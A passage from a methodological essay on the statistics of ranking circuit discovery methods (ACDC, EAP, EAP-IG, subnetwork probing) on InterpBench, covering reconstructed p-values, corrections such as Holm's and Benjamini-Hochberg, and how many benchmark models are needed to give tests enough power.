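| Edge SP and EAP | 0.000031 | 0.887 |
| Edge SP and EAP-IG | 0.307821 | 0.486 |
| EAP and EAP-IG | 0.000648 | 0.111 |

EAP is clearly the worst of the five methods, and Node SP is fourth. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge SP are close together at the top, with A12 values between 0.486 and 0.555. The only significant difference among those three is ACDC's lead over Edge SP (p = 0.028, uncorrected for running ten tests).

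Gupta and colleagues describe ACDC's lead over Edge SP in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their results they call Edge SP "a close third" to ACDC and EAP-IG, but in their conclusion they write that ACDC is "substantially better" than both kinds of subnetwork probing. That is fair for Node SP, where the A12 of 0.742 is a large effect on the scale they use. For Edge SP, the A12 of 0.541 is below that scale's threshold of 0.56 for a small effect. In a later web summary they write that "ACDC works best", which the tests don't fully support, since ACDC's lead over EAP-IG was not significant.

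ACDC was not the best method on every model either. The clearest exception is case 33, a model that labels each token's length as odd or even, where ACDC scored below every method except EAP. Gupta and colleagues leave explaining this result to future work.

### Why the p-values cannot come from the named test

Gupta and colleagues name the Mann-Whitney test. A12 is that test's count divided by the number of cross-comparisons, here 16 × 16 = 256. So with 16 scores per method, an A12 further from 0.5 should always come with a smaller p-value, apart from slight adjustments for tied scores.

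The published numbers break this rule. ACDC has an A12 of 0.555 against EAP-IG and 0.541 against Edge SP, so the p-value against EAP-IG should be smaller than the one against Edge SP, but it is more than three times as large. EAP-IG's advantage over EAP (0.889, which is 1 minus the published 0.111) is also much bigger than ACDC's advantage over Node SP (0.742), yet its p-value is higher.

The signed-rank test fits much better. Sixteen non-zero differences have 65,536 possible sign patterns, so every exact p-value is a whole number divided by 65,536. Five of the published p-values match such fractions to all six decimals:

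- Edge SP and EAP: 2/65,536 = 0.000031
- ACDC and EAP: 4/65,536 = 0.000061
- Node SP and EAP: 10/65,536 = 0.000153
- ACDC and Node SP: 28/65,536 = 0.000427
- Node SP and Edge SP: 1,016/65,536 = 0.015503

If Edge SP beats EAP on all 16 models, the ranks of its losses sum to 0, the smallest possible value. Two sign patterns are this extreme: the one in which Edge SP wins on every model and the one in which EAP does.

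For ACDC and Node SP, a count of 28 means 14 patterns in each direction. These are the patterns in which the ranks of the losses sum to 6 or less:

| Sum of the losing ranks | Which ranks are losses | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, or 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, or 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5, or 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6, or 1 and 5, or 2 and 4, or 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |

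That makes 14, and doubling it gives 28. So the ranks of ACDC's losses to Node SP summed to exactly 6, which means ACDC lost on one, two or three models and won on the rest. Case 33 was one of the losses. Its rank was at most 6, so the gap between the two methods there was among the six smallest of the 16.

The match is unlikely to be a coincidence for 0.015503, because the nearest other p-values the signed-rank test can produce are 0.0131 and 0.0182. The sign-flip test on the mean could also explain the published values, since its p-values are fractions of 65,536 too. But its numerators can be almost any even number, while the signed-rank test allows only certain ones, and all five published values are among those the signed-rank test can produce.

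### The other five p-values

The remaining five p-values are not fractions with a denominator of 65,536. Pairs with a difference of zero would explain this. By default, the signed-rank function in SciPy 1.8.0 (2022) drops those pairs and then uses the normal approximation, without the small continuity correction that some programs apply.

Take ACDC and Edge SP. Suppose they had exactly the same score on six models, and the ranks of ACDC's losses on the other ten summed to 6. For ten differences, the rank total has a mean of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 9.81 under the null hypothesis:

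$$z = \frac{6 - 27.5}{9.81} = -2.19$$

The two-sided p-value is 0.028417, which is the published number. The same recipe reproduces the other four:

- ACDC and EAP-IG: 12 models with different scores and a smaller rank total of 18
- Edge SP and EAP-IG: 12 models and a total of 26
- Node SP and EAP-IG: 14 models and a total of 0, with two of the differences equal in size
- EAP and EAP-IG: 15 models and a total of 0, with a few differences equal in size

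These reconstructions are less certain than the five exact fractions, because a different mix of zeros and ties might give the same p-value. Still, one ordinary function with its default settings accounts for all ten numbers, while the named test doesn't explain any of the contradictions in the table.

All of this is inferred from arithmetic, and Gupta and colleagues never mention a signed-rank test. The names would be easy to mix up, since SciPy calls the paired function "wilcoxon". Anyone can check by rerunning the five methods with their public code and trained models.

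If the reconstruction is right, the normal approximation made some p-values inaccurate, but not by enough to change any conclusion about significance. EAP-IG beat Node SP on 14 models and tied on two. The exact p-value for 14 wins out of 14 is 2/16,384, or 0.00012, and the published value is eight times as large. For ACDC and EAP-IG, the approximate p-value was too small, at 0.099 instead of 0.110. Current versions of SciPy still use the approximation by default in these cases, so upgrading the software would not have fixed the errors.

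### What the named test would have given

The A12 values contain enough information to work out roughly what the Mann-Whitney test would have shown. Multiplying A12 by 256 recovers the count, U. If neither method tends to score higher, U averages 128 with a standard deviation of √(16 × 16 × 33/12), or about 26.5:

$$z = \frac{256 \times A_{12} - 128}{26.5}$$

For ACDC and Edge SP, U is 138.5, which is 10.5 (0.40 standard deviations) above the average and gives a p-value of about 0.69. For ACDC and Node SP, U is 190, which is 2.34 standard deviations above the average and gives a p-value of about 0.02. Tied scores would shift these figures slightly.

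The next table puts the unpaired results beside the reconstructed paired ones. The exact p-values assume that the test drops zero differences.

| Comparison | Models with different scores | Smaller rank total | Signed-rank p, exact | Mann-Whitney p, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC and Node SP | 16 | 6 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| ACDC and Edge SP | 10 | 6 | 0.027 | 0.69 |
| ACDC and EAP | 16 | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
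| ACDC and EAP-IG | 12 | 18 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Node SP and Edge SP | 16 | 22 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| Node SP and EAP | 16 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |
| Node SP and EAP-IG | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| Edge SP and EAP | 16 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0002 |
| Edge SP and EAP-IG | 12 | 26 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| EAP and EAP-IG | 15 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.0002 |

Without pairing, only five comparisons have p-values below 0.05. Four are the other methods' leads over EAP, which are so large that any reasonable test would detect them. The fifth is ACDC's lead over Node SP. The three comparisons that lose significance without pairing are ACDC's lead over Edge SP and the leads of Edge SP and EAP-IG over Node SP.

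In the Node SP and EAP-IG row, the unpaired Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.08, even though EAP-IG apparently never scored lower than Node SP on any of the 16 models. The test misses this pattern because the models differ so much in difficulty that EAP-IG's score on a hard model is often below Node SP's score on an easy one.

The paired results are the ones to believe, since all five methods ran on the same models. The paper's conclusions about significance are therefore more reliable than its description of the test suggests. But a researcher who adds a sixth method and follows that description exactly will run a much weaker test than the one behind the published table, and may conclude that the new method is no different from ACDC when the original analysis would have found a difference.

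### A significant lead with an A12 near 0.5

The difference between ACDC and Edge SP is significant even though A12 is 0.541, barely above the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. An invented example with the same pattern of ranks shows how this can happen.

Suppose methods A and B both score a perfect 1.0 on six models. On the other ten, B scores 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and so on up to 0.95. A's scores on these ten differ from B's by 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on up to 0.020, in any order. A scores higher than B on nine of them and lower on the one where the difference is 0.012.

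The loss has rank 6 among the ten differences, so the exact signed-rank p-value is 28/1,024, or 0.027, the same as for ACDC and Edge SP in the table above. A12 uses all 256 cross-comparisons between A's scores and B's. A's six perfect scores beat B's ten imperfect scores in 60 comparisons and tie with B's perfect scores in 36, which count as 18 wins. A's ten imperfect scores never beat a perfect score. When they are compared with B's imperfect scores on different models, the score on the harder model is always lower, so A and B each win 45 times. On the same model, A wins nine times. The total is 60 + 18 + 45 + 9 = 132, so A12 is 132/256, or 0.52.

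Both numbers are correct. The p-value is small because A wins consistently when the scores differ, and the A12 stays near 0.5 because A's lead is tiny compared with the differences between models. The average lead in this example is about 0.005 AUROC, which few people would care about. ACDC's real lead over Edge SP may be larger, but it can't be calculated from the published p-value and A12.

The significance of that lead is also a little fragile because it is based on ten models. If the ranks of ACDC's losses had summed to 9 instead of 6, the exact p-value would have been 0.064. The p-value also depends on how the test treats the six ties. Pratt's method, which ranks the zero differences before discarding them, gives 0.014 if ACDC lost to Edge SP on one model, 0.033 if it lost on two and 0.080 if it lost on three. The published p-value is consistent with one, two or three losses.

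### Where A12 came from

Gupta and colleagues cite *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* (2014), by Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand, for their choice of statistics. The guide is for software engineers and focuses on software testing. An algorithm that generates test cases at random may find a bug quickly on one run and slowly on the next, so researchers run it many times on the same program and compare the results with those from many runs of another algorithm.

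Those runs are independent, so there is no reason to pair a particular run of one algorithm with a particular run of the other. This makes the Mann-Whitney test and A12 natural choices. A12 is also useful there because it gives the chance that a new run of one algorithm will do better than a new run of the other on the same problem.

On InterpBench, the spread in each method's scores comes largely from differences between the models, and A12 is the chance that ACDC on one randomly chosen model outscores Edge SP on another randomly chosen model. Someone choosing between the two methods doesn't need to know this chance, because they will run the one they pick on the network they already have.

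To use A12 as the guide intends, a researcher could run Edge SP thirty times on case 33 with different random seeds, do the same for Node SP, and calculate A12 for that model alone. Repeating this for every model would give 16 values of A12, none affected by differences in difficulty between models. EAP has no random step once the prompts are fixed, so each of its runs would need a new sample of prompts.

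With a single run per model, a paired effect size is the better choice. The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation can be calculated from the reconstructed rank totals. For ACDC and Edge SP, the ranks of the ten differences sum to 55, so the correlation is (49 − 6)/55, or 0.78. For ACDC and EAP-IG, it is (60 − 18)/78, or 0.54. These correlations put the two comparisons in the same order as the p-values and the opposite order from the A12 values, but they leave out the ties. Gupta and colleagues plot each method's difference from ACDC model by model, so the paired scores exist, and averaging the differences would show how large ACDC's lead over Edge SP is.

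## How should several methods be tested and ranked together?

Gupta and colleagues judge each of their ten p-values against 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. That cut-off allows a 5% chance of a false positive per test, so the chance of at least one across all ten is higher.

If all five methods were equal and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests are not independent, because each method's 16 scores are used in four of them. If ACDC happened to suit these 16 benchmark models unusually well, it would look better than all of the other four methods. False positives therefore tend to occur together, and tables with none are more common than the formula implies. If the scores of five equal methods vary independently and normally around each model's difficulty, the chance of at least one false positive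 is about 29% when there are many models.

So the 40% is only a guide. But the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances, however the tests depend on each other. For ten tests at 0.05, that sum is 50%.

### Guarding against any false positive

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5% by dividing the 0.05 cut-off by the number of tests. With ten tests, each has a cut-off of 0.005, so their individual false-positive probabilities add up to at most 0.05. This limit holds even if the tests are not independent, although Demšar repeats a remark that the correction assumes independence.

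Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and can find more differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on. At the first failure it stops, and every remaining comparison counts as non-significant. These are the steps for InterpBench (the last column belongs to a different procedure, explained below):

| Step | Comparison | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
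|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edge SP and EAP | 0.000031 | 0.05/10 = 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | ACDC and EAP | 0.000061 | 0.05/9 = 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Node SP and EAP | 0.000153 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | ACDC and Node SP | 0.000427 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | EAP and EAP-IG | 0.000648 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Node SP and EAP-IG | 0.000979 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Node SP and Edge SP | 0.015503 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 0.035 |
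| 8 | ACDC and Edge SP | 0.028417 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.099481 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | Edge SP and EAP-IG | 0.307821 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The first six comparisons pass. The seventh fails because its p-value, 0.0155, is above the threshold of 0.0125, and the procedure stops there. ACDC's lead over Edge SP is therefore not significant either, and it would have missed its own threshold too. The exact p-values reconstructed earlier give the same six significant comparisons. After the correction, ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing is significant only for the node version.

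Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%, even though its thresholds get easier to meet at each step. Suppose four of the ten null hypotheses are true. Before its first mistake, the procedure can have rejected at most the six false ones, so it is still dividing 0.05 by at least four. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the four true hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/4 or lower, and the chance of that is at most 4 × 0.05/4, or 5%.

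The correction has a much larger effect on an unpaired analysis. If the p-values had come from the Mann-Whitney test that the paper names, only the four leads over EAP would have remained significant. ACDC's lead over Node SP, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not have met a threshold of 0.0083.

### Using the logic of the comparisons

Holm's procedure separates ACDC from Node SP but does not separate Edge SP from either. Since those two differ, Edge SP cannot be equal to both. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to place such a method in two groups, and says only that the data are insufficient to reach a conclusion about it.

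García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, describe procedures that use this kind of contradiction. One of them, due to Shaffer, settles part of the InterpBench case. After six rejections, four null hypotheses remain: Node SP equals Edge SP, ACDC equals Edge SP, ACDC equals EAP-IG, and Edge SP equals EAP-IG. They can't all be true, because if Node SP equalled Edge SP and Edge SP equalled ACDC, then Node SP would equal ACDC, which the test has already rejected. At most three of the four can be true, so the seventh threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and the p-value of 0.0155 falls below it. The p-value for ACDC against Edge SP is above the same threshold, so that null hypothesis is not rejected.

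That gives seven significant differences and places Edge SP in the leading group with ACDC and EAP-IG, ahead of Node SP. The argument requires that two methods equal to a third also be equal to each other. This is true of average scores but not of win counts, where A can usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A.

Researchers also need to name their procedure before they see the p-values, because someone who turned to Shaffer's procedure only after Holm's had failed would be choosing the result. In García and Herrera's example, with five classifiers on 30 data sets, four, five, six or eight of the ten pairs differed significantly, depending on the procedure.

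### Allowing a small share of false positives

The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the results a study calls significant, with the share counted as zero when no results are significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is designed to keep this rate at 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 1/10 of 0.05, the next with 2/10 of 0.05, and so on. The largest p-value that passes counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. For InterpBench, the last to pass is the eighth, which is 0.0284 against a threshold of 0.040. Eight comparisons are therefore significant, the same eight as with no correction.

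Holm's procedure guarantees that at most 5% of such tables will contain any false positives. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure guarantees that false positives will make up at most 5% of the significant results on average, over many studies. This average doesn't limit the chance that a particular entry is false, and ACDC's lead over Edge SP is much more likely to be false than Edge SP's lead over EAP.

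The original proof of that promise also assumes independent tests. Later work extended it to some kinds of positive dependence, but comparisons between all pairs of methods do not clearly meet those conditions. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence. With ten tests, it divides each threshold by a further 2.93, and only six comparisons remain significant, the same six as with Holm.

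A more practical problem with using the false discovery rate to pick a winner is that strong results elsewhere in the table make the threshold easier for weak ones. If Gupta and colleagues had compared only ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge SP, ACDC's lead over Edge SP would have faced a threshold of 0.0167 and failed. It passes in the full table because Node SP and EAP did badly, which is irrelevant to whether ACDC beats Edge SP. The procedure is better suited to screening many possible effects, where a few mistakes do little harm. Holm's guarantee is the relevant one for a claim that one named method is better than another.

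### Ranking all the methods at once

Demšar recommends starting with a single test of whether the methods differ at all. The Friedman test ranks the methods on each benchmark model, giving 1 to the best and splitting the ranks when methods tie, and then averages each method's ranks. On the six invented models used at the start, the mean ranks are 1.58 for ACDC, 2.00 for EAP-IG, 2.58 for Edge SP, 3.83 for Node SP and 5.00 for EAP. If all methods were equal, each would average about 3. The test statistic measures how far the mean ranks are from that:

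$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of benchmark models, $k$ is the number of methods and $R_j$ is the mean rank of method $j$. The statistic is 18.9 for the invented table, and with five methods any value above about 9.5 is significant at the 0.05 level. This cut-off is a rough approximation with only six models. A significant result means only that some of the methods differ.

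To find out which ones, Demšar suggests the Nemenyi test. Two methods differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

For five methods and a family-wise error rate of 5%, $q$ is 2.728. The critical difference is then about 2.7 ranks with 5 benchmark models, 1.5 with 16 and 0.66 with 86. Two of five methods can be at most 4 ranks apart, so with 5 models the test can detect only a gap of more than two thirds of that range.

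With the six invented models, the threshold is 2.5, and only EAP's gaps to ACDC and EAP-IG are larger. Edge SP beats EAP on all six models, by at least 0.24 each time, but their gap in average rank is still just below the threshold.

Researchers often show the result in a critical difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by mean rank and uses bars to join those that do not differ significantly. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for machine learning on tabular data, uses these diagrams and reports that a group of top models is always statistically tied.

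### Why the other methods affect the verdict

A method's rank depends on which other methods are in the table. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that adding methods can therefore make two evenly matched methods differ significantly. In their example, A beats B by 30 points on ten data sets and loses by 30 points on ten others, so any paired test of the two gives a p-value of 1. They then add three more algorithms, which score between A and B on the data sets where B wins, but never between them where A wins. B now ranks four places above A when it wins and only one place below A when it loses. Its mean rank is 1.5 better than A's, which exceeds the significance threshold of 1.4.

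This could easily happen by accident when someone introduces a new method along with weaker variants of it. Suppose the invented table also included three versions of EAP-IG, each scoring 0.001 below the original on every model. On the five models where ACDC beats EAP-IG, the variants rank below both, so neither method's rank changes. On model 4, where ACDC does badly, all three variants rank above it. ACDC's mean rank worsens from 1.58 to 2.08, while EAP-IG's stays at 2.00, which is now the best.

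Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two others. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two algorithms on 20 data sets, and the sign test detected the difference between them 94% of the time. After they added three much better algorithms, the mean-rank test detected the same difference less than 5% of the time. The three added algorithms always ranked highest, so the original two could never be more than one rank apart, while the critical difference was larger because there were now five methods.

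This would affect InterpBench's results, if the win counts reconstructed earlier are right. EAP's mean rank would be about 4.8 and Node SP's between 3.4 and 3.9. The gap is at most 1.4 ranks, below the critical difference of 1.5, so the Nemenyi test would not find a significant difference between them. Yet Node SP beat EAP on 14 or 15 of the 16 models, and the signed-rank p-value is 0.00015. If the two were ranked without the other three methods, their mean ranks would differ by at least 0.75, above the critical difference of 0.49.

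Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods with the signed-rank test or the sign test, whose p-values depend only on those two methods, and then correcting for the number of comparisons. This is good advice for 16 models, but with eight or fewer, no signed-rank p-value can get below 0.005, so no comparison could pass the first step of Holm's procedure for ten comparisons.

*Beyond IID* (2026) applies this approach on a large scale. It compares 27 methods for tabular data on 142 data sets and finds that 260 of the 351 pairs differ significantly after correction. It justifies the correction by noting that Holm's procedure does not need independent tests. This is true, but the paper names the Holm-Šidák version, whose slightly looser thresholds do require independence or a suitable kind of positive dependence.

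Even with this remedy, the other methods in a study can still affect whether the difference between two methods is significant. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) compared time-series classifiers on 108 data sets, using signed-rank tests with Holm's correction. When they swapped one classifier for another, the difference between two classifiers that had stayed in changed from non-significant to significant. The p-value for that pair was the same both times, but the threshold changed because Holm's procedure sets a stricter threshold when more comparisons remain undecided.

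Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose a matrix of pairwise results that stays the same whichever other methods a study includes. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) also treats this instability as a reason to look for another approach. But dropping the correction would bring back the many chances for a false positive. Publishing the uncorrected p-values next to the corrected verdicts addresses most of the objection, since readers can then apply the correction to whichever comparisons they care about. Gupta and colleagues published all ten, which made the table above possible.

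### How one circuit discovery study corrected its tests

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 0.05 in their study of 75 circuits. They ran 160 tests of how well the circuits worked, and 38 (24%) were significant. They also ran 371 tests of the circuits' structure and 88 of the models' internal representations. Most of these tests compared circuits found with common words to circuits found with rare words, not rival discovery methods.

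The 160 tests need some correction, because without it about eight would have come out significant even if there were no real effects. Controlling the false discovery rate is a reasonable choice for a survey like this, and it implies that on average no more than about two of the 38 significant results are false.

The paper's summary of its 160 tests, which cover 11 topics, does not specify whether each topic was corrected as its own family. The choice changes the threshold for significance. If all 160 tests formed one family, a p-value of up to 0.0119 would count as significant, because there were 38 significant results. One topic has 12 tests and a single significant result, whose p-value would have had to be below 0.0042 if that topic were its own family.

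The correction also does not make the study's main conclusion, that structurally different circuits do the same job, more reliable, because stricter thresholds make it easier to find no difference.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

A researcher who introduces a new method usually wants to know only whether it beats the existing ones. With five methods, that takes four comparisons instead of ten, which raises Holm's first threshold from 0.005 to 0.0125. Demšar therefore advises against testing all pairs in this situation. With four versions of the algorithm in the same paper's decision-tree example, the largest gap in mean rank is 1.18, between the original and the best tuned version. This gap is below the critical difference of 1.25 for testing all pairs but above the 1.16 for comparing only with the original, so only the second approach finds a significant difference.

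García and Herrera reply that a review with no new method has good reason to test every pair. InterpBench fits this description because it aimed to compare existing methods. But Gupta and colleagues' conclusions are mostly about ACDC, so one might count only the four comparisons that involve it. ACDC's leads over EAP and Node SP pass easily. The threshold for its lead over Edge SP is then 0.05/2 (0.025), and that lead still fails with a p-value of 0.0284. It would pass if the researcher also left out the comparison with EAP-IG, because the threshold for Edge SP would then be 0.05. But the researcher would need a good reason to leave it out and would have to make that choice before seeing the scores.

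The comparisons researchers make while developing a method are harder to count. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a new method, none of them truly better or worse than ACDC, and publishes the one that scores best on the 16 benchmark models. Each version has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so if their results were independent, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. Versions of one method tend to score alike, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 2.5%. Applying Holm's correction to the published table does not help, because the table leaves out the 19 discarded versions. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art results, cites earlier research showing that results often vary as much with the choice of settings as the improvements that papers report.

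The solution is to tune on different data from the test data. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 thresholds for ACDC on each language model, using only a control condition that mixed common and rare words. They then used the chosen threshold for every condition and tested it on separate prompts, so the choice could not favour rare words over common ones.

InterpBench now has enough models for something similar. Only two of the 69 newer Tracr-based models nearly repeat a task from the original 16. One is the duplicate-removal task mentioned earlier, and the other computes the fraction of tokens that are x. A researcher could tune a new method and the existing ones equally on the other 67, then run the final versions once on the original 16.

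## How many benchmark models does a trustworthy ranking need?

Suppose method A beats method B on all five models of a small benchmark. Only two of the 32 possible sign patterns are this extreme, so the two-sided signed-rank p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. This is the lowest p-value possible with five models, so A's lead cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, however large it is.

With n models that have no ties, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ:

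| Benchmark models | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 0.0039 |
| 16 | 0.00003 |

A cut-off of 0.05 therefore requires at least six models. A cut-off of 0.005, the first step of Holm's procedure for ten comparisons, requires nine. With only these minimum numbers of models, A must win on every model to meet the cut-off. If A loses on one model out of six, even by the smallest margin in the set, the p-value doubles to 0.0625.

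The sign test and the sign-flip test have the same minimum p-value because they count the same sign patterns. If a test drops zero differences, n is the number of models that remain. ACDC and Edge SP apparently had different scores on only ten of the 16 InterpBench models, so the p-value for their comparison could not have been lower than about 0.002.

Some other tests can give a lower p-value on five models, but each has a drawback. A one-sided test gives 1/32, or 0.031, but is valid only if the researcher decided beforehand to ignore any lead for B. The paired t-test has no minimum p-value. If A leads by 0.040, 0.045, 0.050, 0.055 and 0.060, it gives a p-value below 0.001, but this low value depends largely on assuming that the differences are normally distributed. The normal approximation to the signed-rank test gives 0.043 for five wins out of five, which is lower than the exact test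 can give. Older versions of SciPy switched to this approximation whenever there was a zero difference, so five wins and a tie could wrongly come out as significant.

### The small comparisons of 2023

The first comparisons of automated methods used so few tasks that this minimum matters. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing (SP, the node version) and with HISP, an older pruning method that ranks components by the slope of the loss. They used five tasks. Two were IOI and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Another was completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. The other two used compiled Tracr models, one computing the fraction of tokens that are x and one reversing a list. These are the edge AUROCs from the paper's main setting:

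| Task | ACDC | SP | HISP | ACDC − SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | +0.045 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | +0.047 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | +0.046 |
| Fraction of x | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | +0.154 |
| Reversing a list | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | +0.007 |

ACDC beats SP on all five tasks, by 0.06 on average, but a paired t-test gives p = 0.073. A two-sided signed-rank test gives p = 0.0625, the smallest value possible with five tasks, so it could not have shown a significant difference at the 0.05 level.

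When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of corrupted values, ACDC again won on all five tasks (using the KL divergence where it applies). Its average lead was 0.29, almost five times its lead with corrupted values, but the p-value would again be 0.0625.

The choice of settings had a much bigger effect than the choice of test. With corrupted activations and each task's own metric in place of the KL divergence, ACDC beat SP on three tasks and lost on two, but SP was ahead by 0.06 on average. The paper's appendix calls the overall evidence on ACDC and SP "a mixed picture", which is fair. The main text calls ACDC the optimal algorithm overall, partly on the grounds that it had the best score on reversing a list, but the paper's table gives HISP 0.577 on that task and ACDC 0.200.

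Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three of these tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation). EAP had the larger area under the curve on two, and ACDC with the KL divergence did on the third. They concluded that EAP "outperforms all previous methods", partly because of its speed. EAP is much faster, but three tasks are too few to show a significant difference in accuracy, since even three wins would have given a p-value of 0.25.

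On InterpBench the order reversed, and ACDC beat EAP on at least 15 of the 16 models. The networks were different from those in the earlier comparison, so its small sample may not explain the reversal. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients EAP relies on were very small in their trained models, possibly because they had trained the models until the circuits worked perfectly on the validation data. EAP could therefore be better than ACDC on ordinary language models and worse on InterpBench, and adding more InterpBench models would not settle whether it is.

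### The smallest lead a benchmark can detect

With the minimum number of models, a significant result is possible but may still be unlikely. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means missing one in five such differences.

For a lead to be significant 80% of the time at a cut-off of 0.05, the true lead must be 2.8 standard errors. This assumes that the average paired difference varies from one sample of models to another in a bell curve around the true lead. The observed lead is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true lead were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed lead would fall short half the time. Reaching significance 80% of the time requires a true lead another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations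 below its centre. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) also gives the figure of 2.8.

Since the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, the required standardised difference is:

$$d = \frac{2.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With few models, the true requirement is higher because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation (SD) from the same scores. The next table gives the formula's value, the value for a paired t-test, and the corresponding lead in AUROC for three possible SDs of the differences.

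| Models | d, formula | d, t-test | Lead if SD = 0.02 | Lead if SD = 0.055 | Lead if SD = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 0.075 |
| 86 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.031 |

The signed-rank test needs slightly larger leads than these when the differences are normally distributed. With five models, its power is zero at any d.

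The middle value of 0.055 is the standard deviation of the five differences between ACDC and SP in the table from 2023. Gupta and colleagues plotted their differences without listing them, so there is little other data to use. Five differences give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the differences are normal, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.16, so the smallest lead reliably detectable with 16 models might be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.12. The spread could also be different on InterpBench, because its tasks differ from the 2023 ones.

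In the opening example, one method averages 0.93 and another 0.91. With a standard deviation of 0.055, a true lead of 0.02 has a d of 0.36, and a test on 16 models would detect it only a little more than a quarter of the time. Reaching 80% power would require about 62 models. For the same power, a lead of 0.05 would require 12 models, 0.01 about 240, and 0.005 about 950. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of models needed, so very close comparisons become impractical.

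Correcting for ten comparisons lowers the significance cut-off to 0.005, so the true effect must be larger still. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true d would have to be about 1.05 with 16 models and 0.40 with 86.

### Working out power by simulation

The formula can be inaccurate for AUROC differences, which are often skewed or exactly zero. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends simulation when no formula fits. The researcher states an assumption about how the scores arise, generates thousands of artificial data sets from it, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of these data sets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

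Their opening example is a survey in which 65% of all people prefer dialogue system B. A sample of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30% of the time. The same reasoning applies to win counts between circuit discovery methods. Suppose one method truly beats another on 75% of benchmark models and there are no ties. With 16 models, the better method needs 13 wins to be significant under the sign test, which it gets only 40% of the time. With 86 models, it needs 53 wins and gets them more than 99% of the time.

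Card and colleagues also looked at how often language-processing research has enough power, using GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tests. They estimated that MRPC, a GLUE test set with 1,725 items, can reliably detect an improvement of 1.62 percentage points in accuracy, but the papers they surveyed claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points on it. Only 46% of all the improvements they collected were large enough to detect with 80% power.

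Those numbers do not transfer directly to InterpBench, because one benchmark model is much more informative than one MRPC item. A model contributes an AUROC based on all its edges, while an item contributes a single right or wrong answer. But in both fields, improvements get smaller as the best methods get better, so a benchmark that was big enough to show early progress becomes too small to show later progress.

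A power calculation should not assume that the true lead equals the observed one. Gelman and Carlin recommend using an estimate from outside the study, because a lead that looks interesting in a small sample probably overestimates the true one. Few such estimates exist for circuit discovery, so it is sensible to calculate power for a range of leads, as in the table above, and decide which ones would matter in practice.

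### How often the worse method comes first

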